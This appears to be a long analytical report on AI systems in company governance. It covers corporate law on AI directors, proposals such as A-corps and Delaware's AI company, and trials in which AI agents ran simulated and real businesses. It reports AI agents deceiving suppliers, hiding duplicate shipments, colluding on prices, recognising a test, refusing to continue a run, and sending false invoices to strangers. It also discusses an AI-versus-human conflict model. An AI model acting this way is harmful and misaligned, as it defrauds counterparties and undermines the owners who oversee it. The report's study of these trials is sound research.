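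An AI can most easily take a role in running a company at the executive level, because a board may delegate daily business to almost anyone. Quinn describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop opened as an experiment in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Legally, Luna is no more independent than any other shop manager, because the people behind the company can overrule or replace it.

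### Why a director has to be a person

Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) points out that the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be an individual. The Act has left room for other companies to fill the remaining seats, and an AI-run company might in principle take one of them. But if that company were also a UK company, it would need at least one human director of its own.

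A human director may not simply do what an AI tells her. UK directors must exercise independent judgement. Delaware boards can delegate widely, but they must make some decisions themselves, including whether to approve a merger agreement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. Directors who approved an AI's merger plan that quickly would risk the same finding. They might not owe damages, because Delaware has since let companies shield directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones.

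Some scholars want boards to treat an AI's output like the advice of an outside expert. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert, but the statute requires the expert to be a "person", which an AI is not. Bana and Julka think directors may use a system they cannot fully explain, as long as they oversee how the company selects and tests it, and challenge what it produces.

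These rules protect the board's formal authority better than its actual control over decisions. A director who reads the AI's report, asks sensible questions and then agrees every time may satisfy her legal duties while the AI in effect decides. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives trusted business advice from AI more than advice from colleagues or friends. Under UK law, an outsider whose instructions a board habitually follows is a shadow director and has legal duties, but an AI can't be one because a shadow director must be a person.

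### Four AI systems in the boardroom

Most reports of AI board members describe something weaker than a director. The best-known case is Vital, an algorithm that the Hong Kong venture capital fund Deep Knowledge Ventures said it had appointed to its board in 2014. Bana and Julka write that Vital earned voting rights on investments. The fund's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described it as a board member with observer status. He said the partners had also agreed not to make an investment that Vital did not support. If they kept to that, Vital could block a deal but not make one, and the partners could end the arrangement at any time.

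Aiden Insight has less formal power. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced it in February 2024 as a non-voting board observer that would analyse data, assess risks and monitor compliance. It affects a decision only if the directors act on its analysis. Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London stock exchange, to bring an AI system into its board's work. Bana and Julka describe a pilot and don't mention a board seat or a vote, so the system is best classed as an adviser.

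Only Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, claims to have given an AI a real vote, as an independent board member, in 2025. On a board of nine, one vote settles a matter only when the other eight members split evenly, and Bana and Julka name no decision that the AI's vote settled. The vote's legal force is also uncertain, because Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies has long reserved board seats for natural persons. The government owns the fund and can change the board. If the partners honoured Vital's informal veto, it gave an AI more power over investments than this formal vote does.

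### What the directors hear

An AI can weaken a board without holding a seat on it, by changing what the directors hear. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who has found a possible deal but cannot tell whether it is good. She can ask the board for help or privately consult an AI.

Suppose the board's help is worth 0.9 of a successful deal, after allowing for the other work it neglects, and the AI assesses such deals correctly 60% of the time. Shareholders would want the chief executive to ask the board rather than rely on the AI. But asking reveals the limits of her ability and makes the board more likely to replace her. To encourage her to ask, the shareholders in the model choose a friendlier board, which sometimes keeps a chief executive even when a better one is available. As the AI gets better at solving problems alone, the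 board has to be even friendlier. Her pay falls because her job is safer, so she gains nothing overall and the firm loses value.

An AI that improves the chief executive's own skills also weakens monitoring, although her better work makes the firm more valuable. Giving the directors AI offsets part of this loss, but reverses it only if the technology helps them considerably more than it helps her.

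The model assumes that a firm cannot stop its chief executive from using AI or find out whether she does. This assumption is too strong for a company that logs activity on its own systems, though she could use her own phone. Bana and Julka expect AI to help boards, because directors who now depend on executives for information could use it to check what they are told against public filings and market data. That would raise E, the directors' chance of learning what a project is worth in Aghion and Tirole's model. There is little evidence yet for either prediction.

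### A company with nobody in it

The arrangements above all leave humans able to dismiss the AI. In the mid-2010s Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to remove the humans without changing any statute. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write almost any internal rules into an operating agreement.

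1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
3. She transfers money or property to the company.
4. She withdraws, and under the agreement the company continues without any members.

The algorithm still isn't a legal person, but it can act through the LLC, which is one. Nobody inside the LLC can now change its instructions. If a bakery's founder did this, the software could rent shops, sign contracts and sue a supplier through the company.

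The founder's withdrawal creates a legal problem because it leaves the company without a member. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted as the basis of their LLC law, a company dissolves after 90 days without a member. Delaware's LLC law also dissolves a memberless company unless someone becomes a new member. Bayern argues that the founder can override the 90-day rule in the operating agreement, because the uniform act lists the rules an agreement cannot change and this one isn't on the list. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, replied that courts would be unlikely to accept a result the drafters never intended. It is also odd to say that an agreement binds a company when no party to the agreement remains.

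In Bayern's second version, two LLCs are each other's only member. Neither is ever without a member, so the 90-day rule doesn't apply, though a court could still disregard the arrangement. No court is known to have settled the matter. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, recalls arguing in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly stop an AI from operating a company with no human in charge.

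If courts accepted such a company, it would come closer than anything else in existing law to an AI that controls a business. The software would make the decisions, no member could override them, and the company would keep the proceeds. The founder would have set the objective but could not change it. Outsiders would still have some power over the company, because it would need a bank and a computing provider, and either could refuse to serve it. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

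### Algorithmic corporations

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib take nearly the opposite view in *How to Count AIs* and want the law to create companies for AIs to run, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell which AI did what. In their opening story, a user lets an assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and one of these systems enters a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, several of the AIs no longer exist.

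The proposed remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans own and AIs manage. A sale of ownership takes effect only once it is on public record. The owner gives one AI manager a digital key, and the A-corp cannot take any legally recognised action without it. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other AIs. In a bakery A-corp, for example, one copy of an AI might get permission to buy up to $500 of flour a day. A mill would check that permission before accepting an order, but would not need to know whether the same copy had dealt with it the day before.

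Any act under a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not avoid a debt by arguing that a rogue copy had exceeded its instructions, as an ordinary company sometimes can with an employee. The owners would have limited liability, so they would normally lose no more than their stake. Courts could still reach their other assets if, for example, the owners had left the A-corp with too little money or used it for fraud.

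Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make AIs responsive to the law. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. A manager that shared its key with an AI that had different goals could lose them all, so it has reason to choose its colleagues carefully and avoid lawsuits. A-corps whose managers were careless with their keys would go bankrupt. Over time, the survivors would act like single agents with stable goals, and fines would deter them even if none of the AIs inside cared about the law.

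This argument is entirely theoretical, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in a footnote. An owner has no reason to let the AI spend company money on private goals she doesn't share. She can take the profits as dividends and wind up the A-corp, and an AI that expects this has less to lose from a fine. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay a successful AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own purposes. An owner who did this would have to judge how much of her money to let the AI spend this way.

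A-corps might also grow rich and leave AIs running much of the economy, with great inequality among people. Arbel and colleagues reply that this outcome has to be compared with the alternative. Without A-corps, the returns from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could keep AIs out of critical sectors, limit an A-corp's size according to its record, or require developers to train AIs in different ways so that the AIs don't all share the same goals.

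That answer is reasonable for inequality but less convincing for control, because every remedy on the list depends on governments remaining willing and able to act against the richest organisations in the country. Since humans must own A-corps, it also matters a great deal how many people own them. If ten families owned them all, the AIs would be managing the economy for those families.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

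Delaware is considering a similar form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). A resolution sent the idea to the state's AI Commission for drafting (Delaware News), and a commission subcommittee worked on a "sandbox", a trial in which a few companies get exemptions from normal rules under official supervision (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The resulting bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), is a draft dated 2 June 2026.

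An AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business entity, although only an entity could apply to join the sandbox. Its manager would have to be an AI agent. The draft defines "person" to include an AI only when the word refers to the manager. The AI would run the business without routine human supervision and record every action it took. The member could change the AI's abilities and training, inspect any record, or close the company at will. If the AIC lost its AI, the member would run the business until it appointed another, which it would have to do within 30 days.

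So the AI would have formal authority to manage, which no Delaware corporation can give to an AI director, while the member would keep the profits and the power to override the AI. The draft also addresses the difficulty of proving what software knew or meant, by presuming that an AI knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen.

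Ten officials and appointees would vote on admissions, among them the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. An applicant would have to swear that it could shut its AI down. Each test could last up to 24 months and the sandbox 30 months. AICs could not be banks, and they could test their business only with other organisations, not individual customers. The Secretary of State or her designee could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved.

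The main attraction for applicants is a liability shield, which depends on capital. The company must hold at least a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State, and its assets must exceed its debts by more than that amount. If the minimum is $100,000, an AIC that bakes for cafés passes both tests with $400,000 of assets, including $120,000 in cash, and $250,000 of debt. If its AI then buys contaminated flour and the cafés win $1 million in court, the company owes $1.25 million. If the shield holds, the creditors share the $400,000 and recover about a third of what they are owed.

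But another clause requires the member to add whatever capital keeps the AIC above the threshold, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this would require the member to put in more than $950,000, which would defeat much of the purpose of the shield. The draft does not reconcile the two provisions. The member also loses the shield by using the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or by letting it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

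Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that AI agents will do business anyway, and that a legal identity gives injured parties someone to sue. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The promoters also have their own interests in the plan. Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez, who would chair the committee and set the capital minimum, told a meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reports. Company taxes and fees already provide about a third of those revenues.

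The draft would close Bayern's route for AICs, at least in its simple forms, because an AIC without a member dissolves and one AIC cannot be the member of another. The text does not expressly forbid an AIC from buying the ordinary LLC that is its member, which would create a loop of ownership. The officials running the sandbox could stop such a purchase if they noticed it.

Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November 2026, and Spotlight Delaware says that legislators will not consider it before 2027. In October, U.S. House Oversight Committee chair James Comer asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Under the draft, Delaware's public-records law would not cover records that companies submit to the sandbox, so journalists and researchers would have trouble judging the trial for themselves.

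### Managing property and owning it

By contrast, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would have gone further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The three enacted laws stop an AI from holding property in its own name, but they don't obviously stop a company, which is already a legal person, from owning a bakery and following an AI's instructions.

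A fund manager may decide where to invest $10 billion, but she cannot spend it on herself, and her clients can take it back. An AI that manages a company is in the same position. If it owned the company, it would have no client and could keep the proceeds or refuse to sell indefinitely.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars behind the A-corp, have argued elsewhere that AIs should have such rights. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) starts from a conflict between people and an AI with different goals. If the AI owns nothing and people can switch it off whenever they like, each side may do best by striking first. In a simple example, peace gives each side 3 points, a fight gives each side 1, and a surprise attack gives the attacker 4 and the victim nothing. Each side then scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI can own property and make enforceable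 contracts, both sides gain from trade, and peace becomes worth 5 points to each. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner, because it would get 4 points instead of 5.

Fighting is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. The argument also depends on the AI continuing to gain from trade with people. If the AI became strong enough that a successful attack was worth 6, its contracts would no longer restrain it.

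Salib and Goldstein also make an economic case for letting AIs own property. An AI that keeps some of what it earns has a reason to look for better-paid work and to reveal what it can do. This assumes that developers cannot simply train AIs to work hard without pay, but developers are trying to do so and have partly succeeded. Whether AIs would deserve property for their own sake if they turned out to be conscious is a separate moral question, which Arbel and colleagues also keep apart from their practical case.

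In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personhood for AI, partly because people could use artificial persons to escape liability. A developer could train an AI to favour the developer's interests, give it property and let it take the risks. The AI would legally own the property, but the developer would benefit from it, and creditors could not collect from the developer.

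Wealth that never passes to heirs also accumulates. An AI that earned 10% a year on $1 million and spent nothing would have about $117 million after 50 years. Few people save all their returns for that long, and those who do eventually die and leave their wealth to others. Taxes could slow this growth, but the larger the fortune, the more its owner could spend on resisting them.

AI ownership would also undo much of what the rules on human directors achieve. An AI that owned all the shares in a Delaware corporation could elect an all-human board and dismiss any director who disagreed with it. The company would comply with the law even though its directors would have a duty to run it for the AI's benefit.

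## How well AI systems run businesses

A Delaware corporation's board cannot include an AI, but it can let one run the business. Researchers have tested how well AI systems do this with simulated companies, which are cheap and easy to rerun, and since 2025 with real ones, whose customers can leave.

### Five hundred days at NovaMind

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts language models in charge of NovaMind, an imaginary company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The simulation lasts 500 days, and the score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

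The AI sets prices, buys advertising and server capacity, funds product development and customer support, and negotiates with large customers. It has 34 software tools, can write its own programs, and can search 19 tables of business records. Each simulated customer has a hidden minimum quality they will accept at a given price, which the AI has to infer from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network. The business pays many costs immediately but may wait weeks for the revenue they bring in.

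Competitors also respond, but only by formula. When the AI improves the product, they raise customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement, so a 10-point gain leaves an advantage of 5 to 8 points.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. These are some of the results from the revised version of the paper, which first appeared in June 2026:

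| Manager | Final cash, best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more than the original $1 million. Ranking models by their best run overstates how well erratic models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190, so an owner who had used it to run one company would probably have lost everything.

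The top-ranked program uses no AI. It keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. The Decoder reported that it beat nearly all the models, but in the revised paper it beats every one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers tried many versions of the program in the simulator and kept the best, while the models could not practise. The result shows that a simple strategy would have beaten all the models, but finding one was part of the models' task.

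The score also doesn't measure the state of the company on the last day. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Both still scored well because they had plenty of cash. An owner who wanted to keep the business would have preferred Claude Fable 5, which still had customers in the final week.

Some of the difficulty comes from the software around the model. Every simulated week, the researchers' system erases the record of what the AI has done, except for a file of notes the AI writes for itself. Replacing this system with commercial coding tools made Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse, because they took fewer actions per day. Chen and colleagues also report that in the first round of tests, one of Fable 5's runs ended early because the model refused to continue. In its other two runs, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes had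 to stand in for it.

### A vending machine for a year

Andon Labs tests AI systems by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. According to Epoch AI, this version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports scores as of 24 September. Each model starts with $500. On average, GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. Claude Opus 5.5 finished with $9,235. That is $1,947 less than its predecessor, Opus 5, but within the margin of about $2,100 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's score.

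*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, did worse still, ranking only twelfth by mid-November. The model had recognised the test and remembered details of the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and when customers complained, it thought they were part of the exam. It bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the test does include suppliers who cheat. But because the model doubted that its customers were real, its low score is poor evidence of how it would treat real customers.

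Some of the simulated profit behind high scores may come from conduct that would cost a real company money. In the September tests, Andon Labs found that all three new models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because another language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that a real supplier would not believe. A real supplier could also stop delivering or go to court.

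Andon Labs has also had models compete at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon undercut it. The three models tested in September did not collude.

### From an office fridge to a shop and a café

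In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a real vending business in its San Francisco office, in a joint experiment with Andon Labs called Project Vend. The model once passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought online for $15. Its other failings included giving products away and imagining that it had a body, according to Andon Labs' account, as summarised in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026).

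In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. According to technews, the best models could run the machine at a profit by the end of 2025. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and little to the chief executive.

A similar pair of agents did badly in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked the shopkeeper into giving stock away. The shopkeeper started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. It is harder to make a profit from people who are trying to trick the shopkeeper than from colleagues who want a snack.

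In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a shop with rent and wages to pay, Andon Market in San Francisco, which the AI agent Luna manages. The stock includes board games, books and candles, and Luna ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human staff greet customers and restock the shelves.

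Another agent, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' description of its first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

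A simulation would probably not have included the missing stove. When the café needed a barista, its agent, Mona, advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, Fortune (2026) reports. In September 2026 both the shop and the café were still losing money. technews reports that Andon Labs has seen both businesses improve with each better model and expects them to become profitable.

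### Starting from nothing

Bottleneck Labs, another company that experiments with AI agents, gave seven models a harder task in August 2026. Each got $300, a computer, an email address, a payments account and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none earned anything, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

Qwen 3.8 offered to check strangers' software for faults. When its email services began to block it, it turned to the payments company Stripe, which emails invoices on a seller's behalf. It sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work that it had not done and the recipients had never ordered. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 worth of invoices after bombarding job seekers with offers to rewrite their résumés. Most of the other agents spent much of their time paused, one of them for more than 40 hours straight.

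The trial is weak evidence about whether AI can build a business, because each model had only one three-day attempt and the seven businesses together attracted only 11 genuine visitors. It is better evidence about conduct, because one set of false invoices is enough to show that an agent may send them. The lab also spent about $2,800 on computing, more than the $2,100 it gave the agents to trade with.

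Starting with an existing product didn't help much in an earlier trial. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how the model took over a working phone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to expand it. It ended with 66 users and no new revenue. The model spent $99.50 on a service that supplies product testers and tried to get the testers to pay for the app, so it was in effect trying to buy its own sales. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free.

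*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a similar test of the newest models under stricter rules, which Andon Labs began on 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. They were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, and had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

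All 15 AI-run businesses on the results page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. A firm that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, while another called Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Over so short a period, the ranking favours businesses that never try to find customers over those that spend money to get their first ones.

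### Buying a business that already works

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, buys companies that already have customers so that it doesn't have to find the first ones. Its system, Steve-001, is a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses. All the results published so far come from Skyfall itself.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at the first business rose by 127.7%. Monthly revenue at the second was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought the company, though Skyfall describes the business as stable after five years of decline. Steve had run the third for only a week when Skyfall published these figures on 9 November 2026.

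The first result beats Skyfall's original target of doubling an acquired company's revenue in six months, as reported in BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*. But the percentage is hard to interpret without the starting revenue. A business that grew from $1,000 a month to $2,277 would show the same increase, and might lose money after paying for advertising and computing. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter and had used Steve for "over two months", so some of the increase may have come before the AI took over.

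Steve plans with a model of how customers, costs and revenue affect one another. It forecasts the result of an action, compares the forecast with what happens and revises the model. It can also change its own procedures. During a website update, two agents kept passing a task back and forth, and one of them lacked the access needed to do it. Steve changed its procedures so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes.

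The owner still decides the goals and permissions. Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the type of decision, the cost and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall's example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and review anything larger. NextView, one of Skyfall's investors, said before the launch that humans would also sign legal documents and file taxes.

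These limits make Steve's results hard to interpret. If an owner rejects the worst proposals, the revenue reflects her judgement as well as the AI's. To separate the two, Skyfall would have to publish how many proposals the owner refused and what they would have cost.

### Whose account, and whose off switch

In all these real businesses, people owned the money and could stop the AI. An archived copy of Andon Market's website calls Luna its "Owner", but Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Trend Hunter's *Andon Labs Launches the AI-Led Andon Market* (2026) reports that Luna has a budget and a company card. Andon Labs employs the two full-time staff Luna hired and guarantees their pay.

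The companies behind the vending machine experiment supplied the money and could shut the agents down. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that staff could still check almost every customer conversation by hand. They could not read everything the agents wrote to one another, so they assigned other AI systems to watch for trouble. In the November trial, each business had its own bank account and debit card, and the agents acted without human help, but Andon Labs supplied the money and the platform the agents ran on.

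Skyfall owns the businesses that Steve runs, including their accounts. Skyfall can stop an action before Steve takes it, but only if the checking program correctly recognises that the action needs approval.

Bottleneck Labs opened a bank account for each of its seven agents. When it saw what Qwen and Grok were doing, it halted both and cancelled their invoices. It learned about Qwen's invoices from complaints by strangers who had already received them, so cancelling them could not undo the annoyance. In its earlier trial, the agent could send instructions to the bank through software but had no login details, so it failed to complete one payment. Restricting access in advance stopped that payment without anyone having to notice the attempt.

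### What a human manager would have done

Few of these tests include a person doing the same job. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year on Vending-Bench 2, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's score. That figure is a calculation, and a real person might earn less by missing the best suppliers or getting bored. The original Vending-Bench did have a human baseline, which Claude Opus 4 beat in May 2025.

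Skyfall compared humans and AI agents more directly in late 2025, using a theme-park simulator. According to Stanciuc, human players ran a park several times better than the leading AI agents of the time. Those agents are now about a year old, so the gap may have changed a lot.

The short real-world trials need a human comparison most. Many people with $1,000 and 77 hours would also fail to make a profit, although few would bill strangers for work they hadn't done. The 50-day version of CEO-Bench, in which no model finished with more cash than it started with, also needs a human comparison. A new subscription company often spends money before it earns any, so a good human manager might also be behind after 50 days.

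Human managers also have options that the simulations leave out. NovaMind's AI cannot borrow or sell shares when cash runs low, so a real company might have survived some of its bankruptcies. It also funds customer support without hiring or dismissing anyone. *YC-Bench*, another simulated start-up, adds employees, a growing payroll and clients who act in bad faith. A second benchmark called CEO-Bench, from *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), tests the narrower skill of reallocating resources, using 13 scenarios at seven invented companies. None of these benchmarks shows whether an AI would keep proper accounts or meet its legal duties to staff and creditors when failing to do so was more profitable.

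Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups. If it left two of them with human managers who had the same budget, and published the profits of all five, it would have a small but much fairer test.

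## Algorithmic management of work and production

Luna can order candles for Andon Market but needs people to put them on the shelves. Many companies already manage far larger workforces through algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. Some of this software is AI, and some is a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire these workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them.

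*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) starts from an older account in which bosses direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and identifies two ways algorithms do each. Software directs workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending what to do next. It evaluates them by recording and rating their behaviour, and disciplines them by replacing some and rewarding others. An assembly line also sets the pace of work, but software can change each worker's instructions within seconds, using data the worker may not know it has. The paper's examples predate 2020, and some of the companies have since changed their systems.

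### One courier's evening

Suppose a courier called Ana delivers meals for an app on a Friday evening. The software first uses past orders, the weather and the football fixtures to predict 300 orders between six and nine. If a courier can deliver three an hour, the platform needs about 33 couriers. A planner may check the total for the city, but probably not the figure for each neighbourhood. If the platform pays by the delivery, the couriers bear much of the cost of a forecasting mistake. If only 240 orders come in, each courier makes about seven deliveries instead of nine and, at €4 a delivery, earns about €29 instead of €36.

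The software then schedules shifts by letting the couriers with the best attendance and scores choose first. Ana sees only the shifts that are left. This restricts her choice, and usually nobody reviews it. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced access to shifts for couriers who had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

A delivery app offers Ana, a courier, an order after comparing her location with those of other couriers and estimating when the kitchen will finish. She has perhaps 30 seconds to accept. No human dispatcher could review thousands of such offers an evening. Kellogg and colleagues describe how Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the ride, so drivers could not easily judge whether a trip was worth taking. Uber also made recommendations, such as pressing a driver to go home after three passengers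 in a row had reported feeling unsafe. Workers can refuse an offer, but drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because turning them down could lower their ratings.

While Ana rides, her phone records her location and speed. Employers have collected similar data on truck drivers' braking, idling and lane changes. UPS calculated that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million. In one large warehouse operation, handheld scanners recorded lateness and time spent searching the wrong bin, then combined them into a score. Software selected workers with consistently low scores for review by a manager, who could speak to them.

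Customers supply the ratings. Suppose the app averages Ana's last 100 ratings and suspends anyone below 4.6. Her average is 4.62. A customer with a cold pizza gives her one star, which replaces an old five-star rating, so her average falls by 0.04 to 4.58 and the app suspends her. The kitchen may have been late with the pizza, but the formula includes only the stars. Customers may also discriminate by race or sex, and they don't have to justify a rating, as a manager might have to.

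The app calculates her pay from her completed deliveries and perhaps adds a bonus for finishing ten, which Kellogg and colleagues call rewarding. A person checks the calculation only if she complains. Then the software suspends her account because her rating of 4.58 is below the minimum of 4.6, and it offers her shifts to somebody else. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform had later cleared them. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower error rate would matter to people who lose their income while they wait for an appeal.

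### Setting the pay for a ride

Uber once paid drivers mainly by a published rate per mile and minute, multiplied by a surge factor at busy times, and kept a fixed share. In many places it now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's offer separately, from predictions of the route, the journey time and demand. If the passenger pays £20 and the driver gets £15, Uber keeps 25%. On the next £20 trip it could offer £9 and keep 55%. A driver who sees only her own offer cannot tell whether a lower offer reflects a lower fare or a larger share for Uber.

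*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford, analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had obtained their own data. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, drivers' average pay before costs fell from just over £22 an hour to just over £19, and Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. The larger share alone would have cut drivers' pay by about 5%, but hourly pay fell by about 14%, so lower fares or more unpaid waiting must account for much of the rest. The study compares volunteers' pay before and after the change, without a control group that kept the old system, so the algorithm may not have caused the whole fall.

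Waiting time also limits how much a company can help drivers by raising fares. Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle, in research that began at Uber, examined fare changes in 36 American cities. A higher base fare raised hourly earnings at first, but within about eight weeks they had returned to roughly their earlier level. For example, a driver who earns $30 an hour while carrying passengers, and carries them 60% of the time, makes $18 an hour overall. If fares rise by 10%, she makes $19.80 until other drivers notice and work longer hours. When the added competition cuts her time with passengers to 54.5%, she is back to about $18. Uber sets the price of each trip, but when drivers can log on whenever they like, it has much less control over their hourly pay.

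A ride-hailing company can regain some control by limiting which drivers can log on. New York City sets a minimum payment per trip that rises when drivers across the industry spend more time without passengers. In 2024, Uber and Lyft began locking some drivers out of their apps at quiet times. Drivers who cannot log on do not count as waiting, so the lockouts helped hold down the minimum payment.

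### Who decides what to bake and what to stock

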